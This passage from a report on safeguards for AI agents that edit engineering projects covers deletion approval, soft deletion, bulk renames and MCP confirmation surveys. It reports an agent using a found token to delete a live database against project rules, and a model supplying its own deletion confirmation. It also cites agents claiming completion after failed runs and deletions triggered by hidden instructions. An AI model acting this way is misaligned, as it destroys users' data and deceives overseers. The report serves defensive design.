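A stored credential caused the most widely reported case. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a test version separate from the one customers use, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. It tried to fix a credential problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

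The agent had found an API token, a text key that gives software access to a service, in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token in a single call to Railway to delete the volume that held PocketOS's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, says the deletion took nine seconds. The token was created for adding and removing web domains, according to NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026), but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. PocketOS's project rules prohibited the agent from deleting anything without permission.

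Crane first said that Railway kept the latest backups in the same volume as the data, so they were deleted too, and that the newest copy he could recover was three months old, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable, but that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site. Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. In the meantime, customers had arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

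Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their mind, but the agent called an older endpoint that deleted volumes immediately. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project, but the token the agent used covered the whole account. Abdelwahab admits that the token creation process didn't make this choice obvious. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions and delayed the deletion of backups.

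This incident offers some support for both views but also raises problems for each. The agent worked in a separate environment, as supporters of wider access recommend, but the separation didn't cover credentials. Railway offered a named operation with a defined effect, as supporters of endpoints recommend, but checked only whether the token was valid. Abdelwahab writes that agents can't go rogue on Railway's newer MCP server because it has a fixed set of tools. That is true only if the agent has no other access to Railway, and this one had found a token on the user's machine.

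Before the job starts, a firm with a PLC project needs to search the agent's computer for stored credentials and cancel or narrow any that give access to the original project or the controllers. This applies whether the agent calls endpoints or writes scripts.

### More checks, or tests of the whole result

Supporters of checked endpoints can respond to the evidence of valid but wrong results by adding stronger checks. In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026), for example, the agent reports when a design is ready, and a separate program then calculates how the design behaves under load. The program returns specific failures, such as too much stress, buckling or too little clearance, and the agent revises the design. The agent makes the design decisions, while the software around it runs and measures everything. The paper includes 50 engineering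 briefs, each with requirements that a program can test.

A server for the water works could do something similar by comparing every address with the wiring list and running the valve program against a simulated plant. But somebody would have to build the simulation and keep the list up to date. The simulation also has to identify the valves by physical address. One that used tag names would open the simulated valve 101 whenever the program switched on `A2_V101_OpenCmd`, so it would also miss the swap.

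Supporters of wider access would reply that these are tests of the finished project, so the firm can run them on an isolated copy instead of checking each change. This is a good argument, because a test of how the plant fills and empties a tank needs the whole program, and there is little point in running it after each of 400 renames. Chen, Hu and colleagues also improved results without restricting how the model writes code. Their system generates several versions of a program, repairs compile errors and picks one by running tests that a model wrote beforehand in a separate conversation. The share of correct programs rose from 74.63% to 83.31%. About one in six was still wrong, so someone would have to review the chosen version.

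If a test at the end shows a simulated valve opening at the wrong moment, the engineer doesn't know which of several thousand edits caused it. With checked endpoints, she can search the change log for every edit to that valve's tags. A reference check on each change also finds a broken reference when the agent makes it, before further edits depend on it.

The two kinds of check work well together. People still disagree about whether the checks on single changes justify the work of building endpoints for them. They probably do for a short, well-defined edit such as a rename. They establish much less about a rewritten valve program, so there the firm depends on its tests and its code reviewer.

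## Human approval for deletions

The usual reason for holding deletions until a person approves them is that an engineer can correct a wrong name later but can't correct an object that is gone. Another reason is that deleting one object often removes or breaks several more.

### What disappears along with the object

Revit's programming interface has a delete call that takes the ID of a single element. According to Autodesk's *Document.Delete(ElementId) Method*, the call also deletes any elements that depend entirely on that element, and it returns the IDs of everything it deleted. A program that deletes one wall may get nine IDs back, and Revit shows no confirmation prompt.

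A second call deletes a set of elements and removes any pinned ones without warning, according to Autodesk's *Document.Delete(ICollection&lt;ElementId&gt;) Method*. Users pin elements to protect them from accidental changes, and the single-element call raises an error if the element must be unpinned first. An agent that switches from the single-element call to the set call could therefore unintentionally bypass this protection.

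When someone deletes a level by hand, Revit also deletes the level's views and the doors, furniture and rooms placed on it. A level usually represents one storey. Autodesk's *About Deleting Levels* describes a warning that lists all these items first, so the person can still cancel. An agent that uses the delete call gets its list only after the elements are gone.

A server can get the list earlier by making a trial deletion. *Object Relationships*, a post on the Revit programming blog *The Building Coder*, shows how to do this with a sample by Saikat Bhattacharya. The sample starts a transaction, deletes the element, keeps the returned IDs, and aborts the transaction. Bhattacharya wrote it to display which elements belong to which.

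The sample is old and some of its commands have changed, but Revit still supports the method. Autodesk's *Temporary transactions* recommends something similar for measuring a wall as it was before anyone cut openings in it. Autodesk's *Transaction.RollBack Method* confirms that a rollback reverses all changes the transaction made to the model. For a wall, the server would run:

```
start transaction
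    lost = document.Delete(wall)
roll back

for each id in lost:
    add its name and category to the preview
```

The server looks up the names after the rollback because references to deleted elements are invalid during the trial. The list includes the wall itself, so Autodesk's sample code subtracts one before reporting how many other elements the deletion would remove.

Revit can also list an element's dependants without a trial deletion. According to Autodesk's *Element.GetDependentElements Method*, deleting the element also deletes everything on that list. This doesn't guarantee that the list is complete, so a trial deletion seems the safer basis for a preview.

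Neither list covers damage to elements that remain in the model. For example, a room that loses a wall may stay in the model without a valid area. The server should also compare the remaining elements before and after the trial.

Deleting a PLC tag leaves the program lines that use it in place, so the next compile usually reveals the mistake. But no program line uses the 12 tags in the water works, so deleting them won't cause a compile warning.

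### What counts as a deletion

An approval rule that covers only endpoints with "delete" in their names misses other ways of deleting work, as does a filter that looks for that word in scripts. For example, an agent could replace a program block with an empty block of the same name, which would erase the original contents without changing the number of blocks.

Every edit overwrites something, so requiring approval for all overwrites would burden reviewers with changes as small as a corrected comment. A practical rule is to treat an operation as a deletion if it removes an object, empties it or replaces most of its contents. Edits to a single field can count as ordinary changes, as long as the change log keeps the old value.

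The opposite mistake is to treat harmless operations as deletions. PolicyLayer sells a gateway that sits between the agent and a server and applies rules to each call. PolicyLayer's *SolidWorks MCP Server* sorts the 84 tools of a community server for SOLIDWORKS into 12 that read, 31 that write, 40 that "execute" and one that is destructive, `extrude_cut`, which engineers use to make slots and holes. PolicyLayer warns that destructive tools remove things permanently "with no undo" and recommends blocking them unless a person approves.

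PolicyLayer's rule would require an engineer to approve every slot, even though a cut is an ordinary construction step in a CAD part and deleting the step later restores the material. `run_macro` and `run_vba_macro`, whose code could delete features or whole files, are in the "execute" group with `sketch_arc`, which draws an arc. PolicyLayer shows sample rules for the other three groups but not for this one.

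Somebody who knows the engineering software therefore has to review each tool. Until then, it is safer to assume that a tool is destructive. MainWP, which makes a dashboard for managing WordPress websites, treats every operation as destructive unless it is explicitly declared non-destructive. From version 6.3, the dashboard's safeguards also cover updates, which can overwrite a working site.

### A procedure for the 12 tags

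The agent first calls the `request_tag_deletion` endpoint with the 12 tag names. This call deletes nothing. The server searches the project's cross-reference list, which has no entries for these tags, and then compares the names with a list exported from the control-room display. Two of the 12 are on that list. Both carry readings directly from sensors, so an operator screen can show them even though the PLC program never uses them.

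The server then prepares a preview:

```json
{
  "request": "del-0093",
  "tags_to_delete": 12,
  "used_in_program": 0,
  "used_elsewhere": [
    { "tag": "PT301_RAW", "read_by": "Operator screen 'Outlet'" },
    { "tag": "FT12_OLD", "read_by": "Operator screen 'Outlet'" }
  ],
  "not_checked": ["Reporting database", "Second controller"],
  "restorable_for": "6 months after loading"
}
```

An engineer can see from the `not_checked` line whom to call before she decides. Without that line, she could easily take the empty cross-reference list as proof that nobody needs the other ten tags.

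The server stores the request with each tag's internal number, data and state hash, along with the exact preview. The agent receives the request number but can't edit the request, so it has to make a new one to delete another tag. The server should build the preview from project data and leave out the agent's explanation, because an agent that has misunderstood a tag will probably describe it wrongly too.

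An engineer opens the request on a page outside the agent's conversation and logs in under her own name. The agent must not have her password. If the agent can operate the browser on her workstation, it could click the approval button once she has logged in, so the page should also require something the agent can't supply, such as a code from her phone. She keeps the two sensor tags and approves deleting the other ten.

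The agent's call can stay open while the engineer decides. Tabularis, a desktop database program, does this, according to its *MCP Approval Gates*. The document recommends mentioning the wait in the agent's prompt, so that the agent doesn't conclude after 30 seconds that the tool is unavailable. Keeping the call open works if the engineer is at her desk. If the decision may take a day, the server should return the request number immediately and let the agent continue with the renames. A request that nobody answers in time must count as refused.

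After approval, the server gets exclusive access to the project, compares the state hashes and repeats the searches. If a colleague has since started using one of the ten tags, the server does not delete that tag without a new decision. Otherwise it carries out the stored request itself and logs the approval.

The last step is to keep each deleted tag's data in an archive on the server. A separate endpoint can restore the tag after checking that nobody has reused its name or address. The storage period should depend on how long a mistake could go unnoticed. The 48 hours that Railway allowed for website deletions before the PocketOS incident would be too short for a tag that somebody reads only for a monthly report. Six months is practical, since ten tags take up only a few kilobytes. The period should start when an engineer loads the changed project onto the controller, because the display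 keeps getting its values from the old program until then.

### Tokens from a person and tokens from the model

A token can prove that an engineer approved the deletion only if the model can't obtain it without her. The community server for TIA Portal gives its preview token directly to the model, so that token can't prove approval. MainWP has a similar weakness. It rejects a destructive call without confirmation parameters, but its documentation makes the model responsible for describing the change and getting the user's approval.

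In the procedure for the 12 tags, the server could issue a token after the engineer logs in and approves the deletion, and tie that token to the stored request. The server carries out the deletion, so the token doesn't need to pass through the model.

A confirmation setting that the model fills in is weaker still. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, built a test server that deletes a note only if the call includes `confirm=true`. When a user asked to delete a particular note, the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash included the setting in its first call in 135 of 160 runs, without waiting for the server to request it or asking the user. This did no harm because the user wanted the note deleted, but the server received a confirmation that no person had given.

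### How many tools and hosts ask anyone

*When Neither Side Confirms*, a preprint from November 2026, mainly surveys how often users are asked for approval. MCP allows two ways of asking. The host can show a prompt before it forwards a call, or the server can send the user a question through the host, which the protocol calls elicitation. Some hosts don't support elicitation, and a server cannot detect whether the host has already prompted the user.

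Yao and colleagues took 1,000 server repositories from the official MCP registry, consisting of the 200 with the most stars on GitHub and 800 chosen at random. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two language models classified a sample of 366 tools, a third settled their disagreements, and 269 tools turned out to be destructive. The researchers sorted these into five tiers and estimated how common each tier is among all destructive tools:

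| Tier | What happens when the model calls the tool | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The tool runs | 70% |
| T1 | The tool runs, but carries a label that marks it as destructive | 20% |
| T2 | The tool runs if the model supplies a confirmation setting or token | 8.9% |
| T3 | The server asks the user, but the tool runs anyway if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| T4 | The tool refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

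The procedure for the 12 tags belongs in T4, and the TIA Portal token belongs in T2. About 90% of destructive tools (95% interval, 82% to 95%) are in T0 and T1, where the server has no confirmation step. The split between those two tiers is much less certain. The program that searched for destructive tools missed 83% of them in the 40 repositories the researchers checked completely, so the estimates depend heavily on those 40.

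Even servers that request approval often don't require it. The researchers found 168 destructive tools that use elicitation by default. If the host can't relay the request, 38 of them don't run, 30 run anyway, and 100 accept a setting that the model can fill in.

AI coding agents traced how 41 open-source hosts handle an ordinary tool call under their default settings. A second agent repeated this for 20 of the hosts and reached the same results. Seven hosts, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, prompt the user for approval. Codex CLI uses the tool's labels to decide, and Qwen Code uses a language model. The remaining 32 have no approval step. Sixteen of these are finished applications, such as Cline and LibreChat, and the other 16 are toolkits for building agents. The toolkits are perhaps less worrying, because their makers expect developers to add an approval step and 12 of them provide a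 way to do so.

A server for QGIS, a program for maps and geographic data, shows how a server and its client can each rely on the other to ask for approval. According to its release notes (QGIS, 2026), the server's own confirmation has been off by default since version 0.11.0 so that users don't get two prompts. Yao and colleagues quote the developer's reason: "MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". VS Code does this, but a user of Cline with default settings would get no prompt from either the client or the server.

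The researchers then paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool would run without anyone's approval. The share rises to 74.9% with the toolkits included. It falls to 47.5% with seven closed-source applications added, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, so the result depends considerably on which applications are counted. In live tests with five low-cost models, four carried out a deletion requested by hidden instructions in 479 of their 960 runs.

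*When Neither Side Confirms* also calculates what would happen if hosts or servers changed their behaviour. The figures below are for the 25 applications. The last column covers tools that the search program wrongly flagged as destructive, and gives the share of pairs in which the user would be asked a question anyway.

| Change | Runs unapproved | Server refuses | User asked about a harmless tool |
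|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays the server's questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool's labels declare it safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without an answer from the user | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Better support for elicitation would achieve little, because so few tools use it. Prompts from the host would achieve far more, but users would have to answer many more questions about harmless tools. The remaining 5.4% are mostly a labelling problem, since these tools are labelled read-only or non-destructive. If the tools that the search program missed were included, the figure would be at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

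If every destructive tool refused to run without an answer, most would be unusable on today's hosts. Some would refuse even after a person had approved the action, because the server can't detect that the host has already asked. Yao and colleagues suggest letting a host declare to the server that it obtains human approval. A separate approval page, like the one in the procedure for the 12 tags, works with any host and so avoids the problem.

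The survey has other limits. It covers only default settings, which operators can tighten and users can loosen by clicking "always allow". It counts every pair equally, although some hosts have far more users than others. Two people rechecked 60 of the tools and agreed with the models' tier for 58, but they thought some actions classed as destructive, such as renaming a project, were reversible. Leaving out such actions would remove about 12% of the destructive tools. The survey also didn't look at engineering software separately, so a firm should test its own setup by telling the agent to delete a scratch tag and checking whether anyone is asked to approve it.

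### Do people read what they approve?

Yao and colleagues checked whether an approval step exists but didn't examine whether people read the prompt. Critics of approval prompts often cite Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that users accept 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. The post presents this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

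The figure can't show this by itself, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the requests should have been refused. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful reviewer who refuses exactly those ten approves 99% of requests, while a careless one who refuses 70 at random approves 93% and on average catches fewer than one of the ten. The figure also covers all kinds of commands and file edits, and people may well read a deletion request more closely than a request to run a test.

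Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment that provides better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, which uses a language model to judge each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

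The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose plant might stop. Anthropic also published the experiment in a product announcement explaining why it had made auto mode the default, without the detail of a research paper. Still, the result is bad enough that a firm shouldn't count on an engineer to catch a wrong deletion in the middle of a long series of prompts.

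In the same post, Anthropic gives a newer approval rate of 97% for permission prompts, but adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Users may reject a plan because they want a better one, not because it is dangerous. But they evidently read the plans, which suggests that one request for the whole set of deletions would get more attention than 12 separate prompts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions ran because the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

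*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) summarises research showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be supervising by interrupting rather than by approving each action. This may suit programming, where a user can often undo a bad edit. It suits deletions less well, because the object may be gone before anyone interrupts.

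### Fewer prompts and risk tiers

Asking for approval less often doesn't automatically lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group approved every action separately. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

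The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person. But the share of unwanted actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower in the group with rules. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. They then approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. The groups differed in several ways, so the rules themselves may not be the cause, and an engineer who knows the plant might choose better. Still, the result weakens the idea that people decide well when they are asked fewer questions.

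Risk tiers limit requests for human approval to the operations that could do the most harm. Anthropic describes three tiers in its auto mode. Tools that can't change anything and actions the user has explicitly allowed run immediately. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because programmers can review them in version control. A language model judges most other actions, including shell commands.

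That model let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but inferred too much from something the user had said. Anthropic's incident log shows agents making similar mistakes with deletions. One agent, asked to "clean up old branches", deleted branches on the remote server that the user may have wanted to keep. Another, told "cancel my job", tried to delete the job with the most similar name. "Remove the unused tags" is just as vague, so the stored request identifies each of the 12 tags by its internal number. Anthropic writes that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

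Tiers for the water works could look like this:

| Operation | What a mistake could cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Search or read tags | A wrong report | The server, by checking permissions |
| Rename a tag that only the program uses | A confusing name until someone corrects it | The server, by its usual checks |
| Delete a tag with no known use | A missing value until someone restores it | An engineer, from a preview |
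| Rename or delete a tag that a display reads | Operators lose a reading | An engineer, after asking the people who use the display |
| Load the project onto the controller | A valve opens at the wrong time | An engineer, who does it herself |

The fourth row includes renames because the display loses its value whether the item is renamed or deleted. Basing tiers on consequences can therefore raise an operation's tier as well as lower it, but the server needs the list from the display to determine which row applies.

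### Previews that state the consequence

People do decide better when the request tells them more. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated office agent. Half the requests would have broken a restriction that the user had set earlier, such as sending an auditor "summary totals only". Each volunteer used one of four kinds of approval screen:

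| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The description and the exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The inputs, the user's restriction and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

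Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The improvement in the final step, from the log to the statement of consequences, could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved about one in four forbidden requests, although they had only 12 requests to judge and half were forbidden. An engineer who sees a bad request once a month would probably be less alert.

An approval request that asks "Delete 12 unused tags?" would match the first row. The warning "The Outlet screen will lose its pressure and flow readings" is closer to the last row, and it should appear at the top of the request, above the ten tags with no known use.

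A long list of deletions can also hide the important ones. In *Delete Level*, a request on Autodesk's forum, a Revit user welcomes the warning that lists everything Revit will delete along with a level, but finds the significant losses hard to spot. The user probably doesn't care about losing 187 dimensions, and wants Revit to group the list into annotations, views and modelled elements.

### Soft deletion instead of approval

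The more radical response is to stop asking for approval and make deletions reversible. With soft deletion, the software sets an object aside and erases it only after a fixed period, as the archive in the procedure does. The QGIS server has partly adopted this approach. After its own confirmation step was switched off, version 0.15.0 added project checkpoints that let a user undo a whole run of changes, according to the October release notes from QGIS (2026).

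Soft deletion still works if the approver wasn't paying attention, and it also allows recovery from mistakes that no approver could have found at the time. Suppose the reporting database uses one of the ten tags that the engineer approved for deletion. The preview would not have shown this, but she can restore the tag when the monthly report comes out with a gap. For tags with no known use, the archive probably prevents more lasting damage than the approval does.

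Restoring an object is harder when its deletion has cascaded to other objects. To bring back a Revit level, someone would also have to restore its rooms, doors and views, and the references between them. It may be easier to go back to an older version of the model, but that would discard colleagues' later work.

Restoring a deleted object from an archive also doesn't undo what happened while it was missing. If the two sensor tags disappear, operators may run the plant for a night without seeing the outlet pressure. Interrupting the engineer for a decision is worthwhile here because she can ask the operators whether they still use that screen.

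The agent must also be unable to empty the archive or shorten its storage period. Otherwise, it could still erase a tag permanently, with two calls instead of one.

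## Changing hundreds of items at once

Supporters of both views say batch work is their approach's strong point. A server applies the naming rule to the 400th tag just as it does to the first, and it can return every failure in one list. The change log records each old and new name, so a program can swap them to undo only those renames, without touching colleagues' later work.

An agent with `rename_tag` needs at least 400 calls to make 400 renames, while a script makes them all in one go. Supporters of wider access rightly object to this, but the problem comes from endpoints that change only one item per call. An endpoint that accepts the whole list removes most of the problem while keeping the checks.

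### What separate calls cost

If the host asks the engineer to approve each of 400 renames and she takes 20 seconds to answer each time, the approvals take about 2 hours and 13 minutes. At 33 seconds each, the median time for the best approval screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, they take 3 hours and 40 minutes. She would probably stop reading the prompts long before the end, since Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts.

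Separate calls also use up the model's capacity. Language models process text in tokens, which are pieces of a few characters each and have nothing to do with the preview tokens that a server issues. Every call and every reply adds tokens. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) measured how 20 agent configurations coped as a task needed more calls in a row:

| Calls the task needed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
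| 2 | 91.2% |
| 6 | 87.5% |
| 14 | 85.0% |
| 30 | 0.0% |

The success rate fell to zero at 30 calls because each task had a limit of 128,000 tokens. Of the 80 attempts, 69 exceeded the limit, and none got past 23 calls. A larger limit would let the models make more calls before failing, so the zero doesn't measure their skill. But the water works job needs 1,200 calls if the agent reads, previews and applies each rename separately.

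The best-known figures on the savings from code are also the least useful here. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, published in November 2025, describes a workflow that falls from 150,000 tokens to 2,000 when the agent writes code and loads only the tool descriptions it needs. Carey, in *Code Mode*, reports that Cloudflare's server covers an interface of more than 2,500 endpoints with two tools. Their descriptions take about 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.17 million for one tool per endpoint. (The summary of the Italian version of Cloudflare's *Code Mode* (2026) gives over 2 million.)

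Both savings come mainly from not loading long tool descriptions. A server with three tools for renaming tags has little to save there.

Comparisons on actual tasks found smaller savings. AIMultiple's *Code execution with MCP* tested browser tasks, and Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) tested the company's own server, which gives the agent a single tool for running Python.

| Source | What it counted | Separate tools | Code | Saving |
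|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One illustrative workflow | 150,000 | 2,000 | 98.7% |
| Carey | Tool descriptions only | 1.17 million | About 1,000 | 99.9% |
| AIMultiple | All tokens in a browser benchmark | 775,197 | 175,081 | 77.4% |
| Red Hat | Token overhead on identical tasks | Not given | Not given | 53% |

In AIMultiple's test, the model's output rose from 4,345 to 9,585 tokens because it had to write the programs. Providers usually charge more for output than for input, so the cost would fall by somewhat less than 77%. None of these tests involved hundreds of edits to one engineering file.

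Accuracy probably matters more than price for the renames. Anthropic warns that models may make more mistakes when they copy large amounts of data from one call to the next. mbgsec's *Code execution with MCP* (2025), a comment on Anthropic's post, calls models "lossy data manipulators" at scale. A loop that reads the names from the wiring list avoids these copying errors, however long the list is.

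Loops can also fail because a call has invalid inputs. *MCPGen* (2026) tested programs that models wrote to combine MCP tools, and sorted 743 failures by their error messages. The largest group, 31.9%, was calls whose inputs didn't match a tool's schema. The software rejects such a call before making any changes, but if it is the 237th call in a loop, the first 236 renames have already happened. A bulk endpoint can check all 400 inputs before changing anything.

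### How one TIA Portal server handles bulk work

Czarnak's server for TIA Portal, which requires a preview and a single-use token for every write, isn't intended to cover batches. Its instruction file, on SkillsMP, assigns loops and "bulk changes over many blocks" to scripts. A table of example tasks reproduced on Ecosyste.ms goes further and assigns the reading and writing of blocks and tags in general to Python. A later copy of the policy, skills.sh's *tia-openness-roadmap* (2026), gives the MCP tools priority for single steps and allows Python for longer jobs only if its documentation covers the exact operation.

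One can see why. With separate previews, 400 renames would take 800 calls. But the scripts lose the protection that the token provides:

| Risk | Single change through the server | Bulk change through a script |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has computed the effect | The server refuses a write without a preview | The script can write immediately |
| A colleague has edited the project since | The server refuses the token | The script has to include its own test |
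| The agent applies something other than it planned | The token fits only the previewed input | Nothing ties the script to a plan |
| The change breaks the program | The workflow recommends a compile check afterwards | The instructions require a compile check afterwards |

The scripts' safeguards are instructions to the model. SkillsMP's *tia-python* requires generated code to treat deletions and bulk overwrites as destructive, and to wrap destructive changes in a transaction where the programming interface supports it. The agent must not present the result as deployable until it passes a compile check. These rules are sensible, but Sen's agent often skipped rules of this kind.

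The strict protocol applies to a one-tag edit but not to a 400-tag edit, which is covered only by the written advice. If the aim is to limit damage, the larger edit is the one that needs the strict protocol. This gap would matter much less if the edits were made on an isolated copy.

The commands Glama lists for another community server offer a compromise. The user or agent pulls the tag tables out of the project as files, edits them, runs `tia push preview` to get one preview of the whole batch, and then pushes everything back.

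For tags, there may be a more basic obstacle. *TiaCommander* has a `rename` action for tags, but it always rejects the request. According to its documentation, Siemens' programming interface in version 19 of TIA Portal lets a program read a tag's name but not change it. Deleting the tag and recreating it under the new name would leave every use in the program pointing to the old name. SkillsMP's Python instructions do show a general command that sets an object's name, but they don't specify whether it works for tags.

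The behaviour may differ between versions, so a developer should try it on a scratch tag. If the interface can't rename tags, a bulk endpoint would have to rewrite the program's 2,800 references itself, and so would a script.

### One request for 400 renames

Bulk endpoints for engineering files already exist. mk92at, in *pyrevit-mcp*, a community server for Revit, offers `set_parameters`, which changes many parameters in one transaction and leaves one entry in the Undo menu. It has no dry run, though, and its developer calls the whole connection a prototype. For the water works, the agent could send a list like this one, shortened to two renames:

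```json
{
  "name": "preview_renames",
  "arguments": {
    "read_id": "rd-7e20b4",
    "changes": [
      { "tag": "V101_OPN", "new_name": "A2_V101_OpenCmd" },
      { "tag": "VLV_207_Open", "new_name": "A3_V207_OpenCmd" }
    ]
  }
}
```

The `read_id` refers to one state hash for all 400 tags. The server also keeps a hash for each tag, so that if the combined hash no longer matches, it can name the tags that have changed. It then tries out the whole batch:

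```
if the list has more than 400 changes:    refuse
take exclusive access
if the combined state hash differs:       refuse, and name the changed tags
begin transaction
    make all renames
    run every test on every tag, and collect the failures
roll back
store the list as batch bt-0217
return the preview and all failures
```

The server should report all failures together instead of stopping at the first. If four names are wrong and it reports one at a time, the agent needs five attempts, each with a full trial.

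The job should determine the cap on the number of items. The owner has 400 valve tags to rename, so a list of 2,000 means the agent has misunderstood something. The server should apply the cap to the whole job, because otherwise the agent could send the 2,000 renames as five lists of 400. A cap also limits how long colleagues have to wait while the server holds exclusive access. The endpoint accepts only renames, so nobody can approve a deletion by overlooking it in a long list.

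To apply the batch, the agent sends only the batch number, `bt-0217`. The server already has the list, so the model doesn't have to copy 400 pairs of names again. Ideally, the model has a program in a sandbox build the list and call the endpoint, so it never has to write out the names itself. Cloudflare gives generated code a function for making requests and keeps the credential outside the sandbox, so the program can reach the endpoint but can't log in to anything else.

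### When new names overlap old ones

Suppose the owner has added a valve at the start of a pipe, and the next three valves move up by one number. `V101_Open` becomes `V102_Open`, `V102_Open` becomes `V103_Open`, and `V103_Open` becomes `V104_Open`. If the agent renames `V101_Open` first, the server refuses because another tag already has the name `V102_Open`. The agent can avoid this by starting with `V103_Open` and working backward, but no order works when two tags exchange names.

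A refusal is the harmless outcome. If a script renames by replacing text in exported program files, one line of the list after another, nothing stops it:

| Text replaced so far | Uses of the first valve | Uses of the second valve | Uses of the third valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | `V101_Open` | `V102_Open` | `V103_Open` |
| `V101` by `V102` | `V102_Open` | `V102_Open` | `V103_Open` |
| `V102` by `V103` | `V103_Open` | `V103_Open` | `V103_Open` |
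| `V103` by `V104` | `V104_Open` | `V104_Open` | `V104_Open` |

Every command now goes to the third valve. All the references still resolve, so the program probably compiles. Running the replacements backwards doesn't restore the original names, because the text no longer shows which name each `V104_Open` had before.

A script can avoid this by going through the original text once and looking up each name in the complete list, so it never replaces a name it has just written. An endpoint that uses the software's own rename function can give all 400 tags temporary names and then their final ones. If both steps run in one transaction, nobody sees the temporary names.

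In both cases, the test for duplicates has to look at the final set of names:

```
remaining = all 2,000 names minus the 400 old names
if a new name occurs twice in the list:   failure
if a new name occurs in remaining:        failure
```

This accepts the chain of three valves and the exchange, which a check of one rename at a time would refuse.

### All or nothing, or item by item

If one name in a list of 400 is invalid, the server can refuse the whole batch or rename the other 399 tags. Refusing the whole batch keeps the project consistent and makes changes easy to undo. But if each name has an independent 1% chance of being invalid, the chance that all 400 are valid and the batch succeeds at the first attempt is only 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%.

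Committing item by item lets other renames go through when a few names are bad, but it can leave related items named inconsistently. A valve with three new names and one old one is more confusing than a valve with four old ones. One failure can also cause others when each item is taking the next one's current name. If the rename of `V103_Open` fails, `V102_Open` can't take that name, so `V101_Open` can't become `V102_Open`.

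A reasonable compromise is to commit the batch in groups that belong together. For the water works, a group would be the four tags of one valve, plus those of any other valves in the same chain or exchange. If four different valves each have one bad name, the server renames 384 tags and leaves 16 alone. The agent then corrects the four names and sends a second, smaller batch.

Partial commits only work if someone knows which changes went through, and the agent's own account isn't reliable enough. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), which tests agents on scientific workflows, found that 61.2% of runs that scored below 50 ended with a message that sounded as if the work was complete, compared with 90.1% of passing runs. The server should return the outcome for every tag and write the same list to the change log. To reverse the batch, it swaps the old and new names in the rows marked as committed and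 runs them as a new batch, with the same checks.

### Sending the same request twice

The connection may drop after the agent asks the server to apply the batch but before the reply arrives. A single-use token would make the server refuse a second attempt, which prevents a double change without telling the agent whether the first attempt worked.

The batch number can do both jobs. When the server finishes a batch, it stores the result under that number. If it receives the same number again, it returns the stored result without changing the project again. Programmers call such a number an idempotency key, because an operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The server should issue the number, because a model that generates its own might use a different one on the second attempt.

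A crash can still happen after a change is made but before its result is stored. For renames, the server can then check the project to see which changes went through, since each tag has either its old name or its new one. That wouldn't work for a request to raise 100 alarm limits by 5%, because a limit of 10.5 could be a raised value or an unraised one. Bulk endpoints should therefore take the final value of each item, never an increase. Sending the old value also helps. To set a parameter of a technology object, such as a motor axis, through TiaCommander, the caller has to supply the current value. The server refuses the write if the supplied value doesn't match, and otherwise returns the old and new values with a ready-made undo command.

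### Batches that reach other systems

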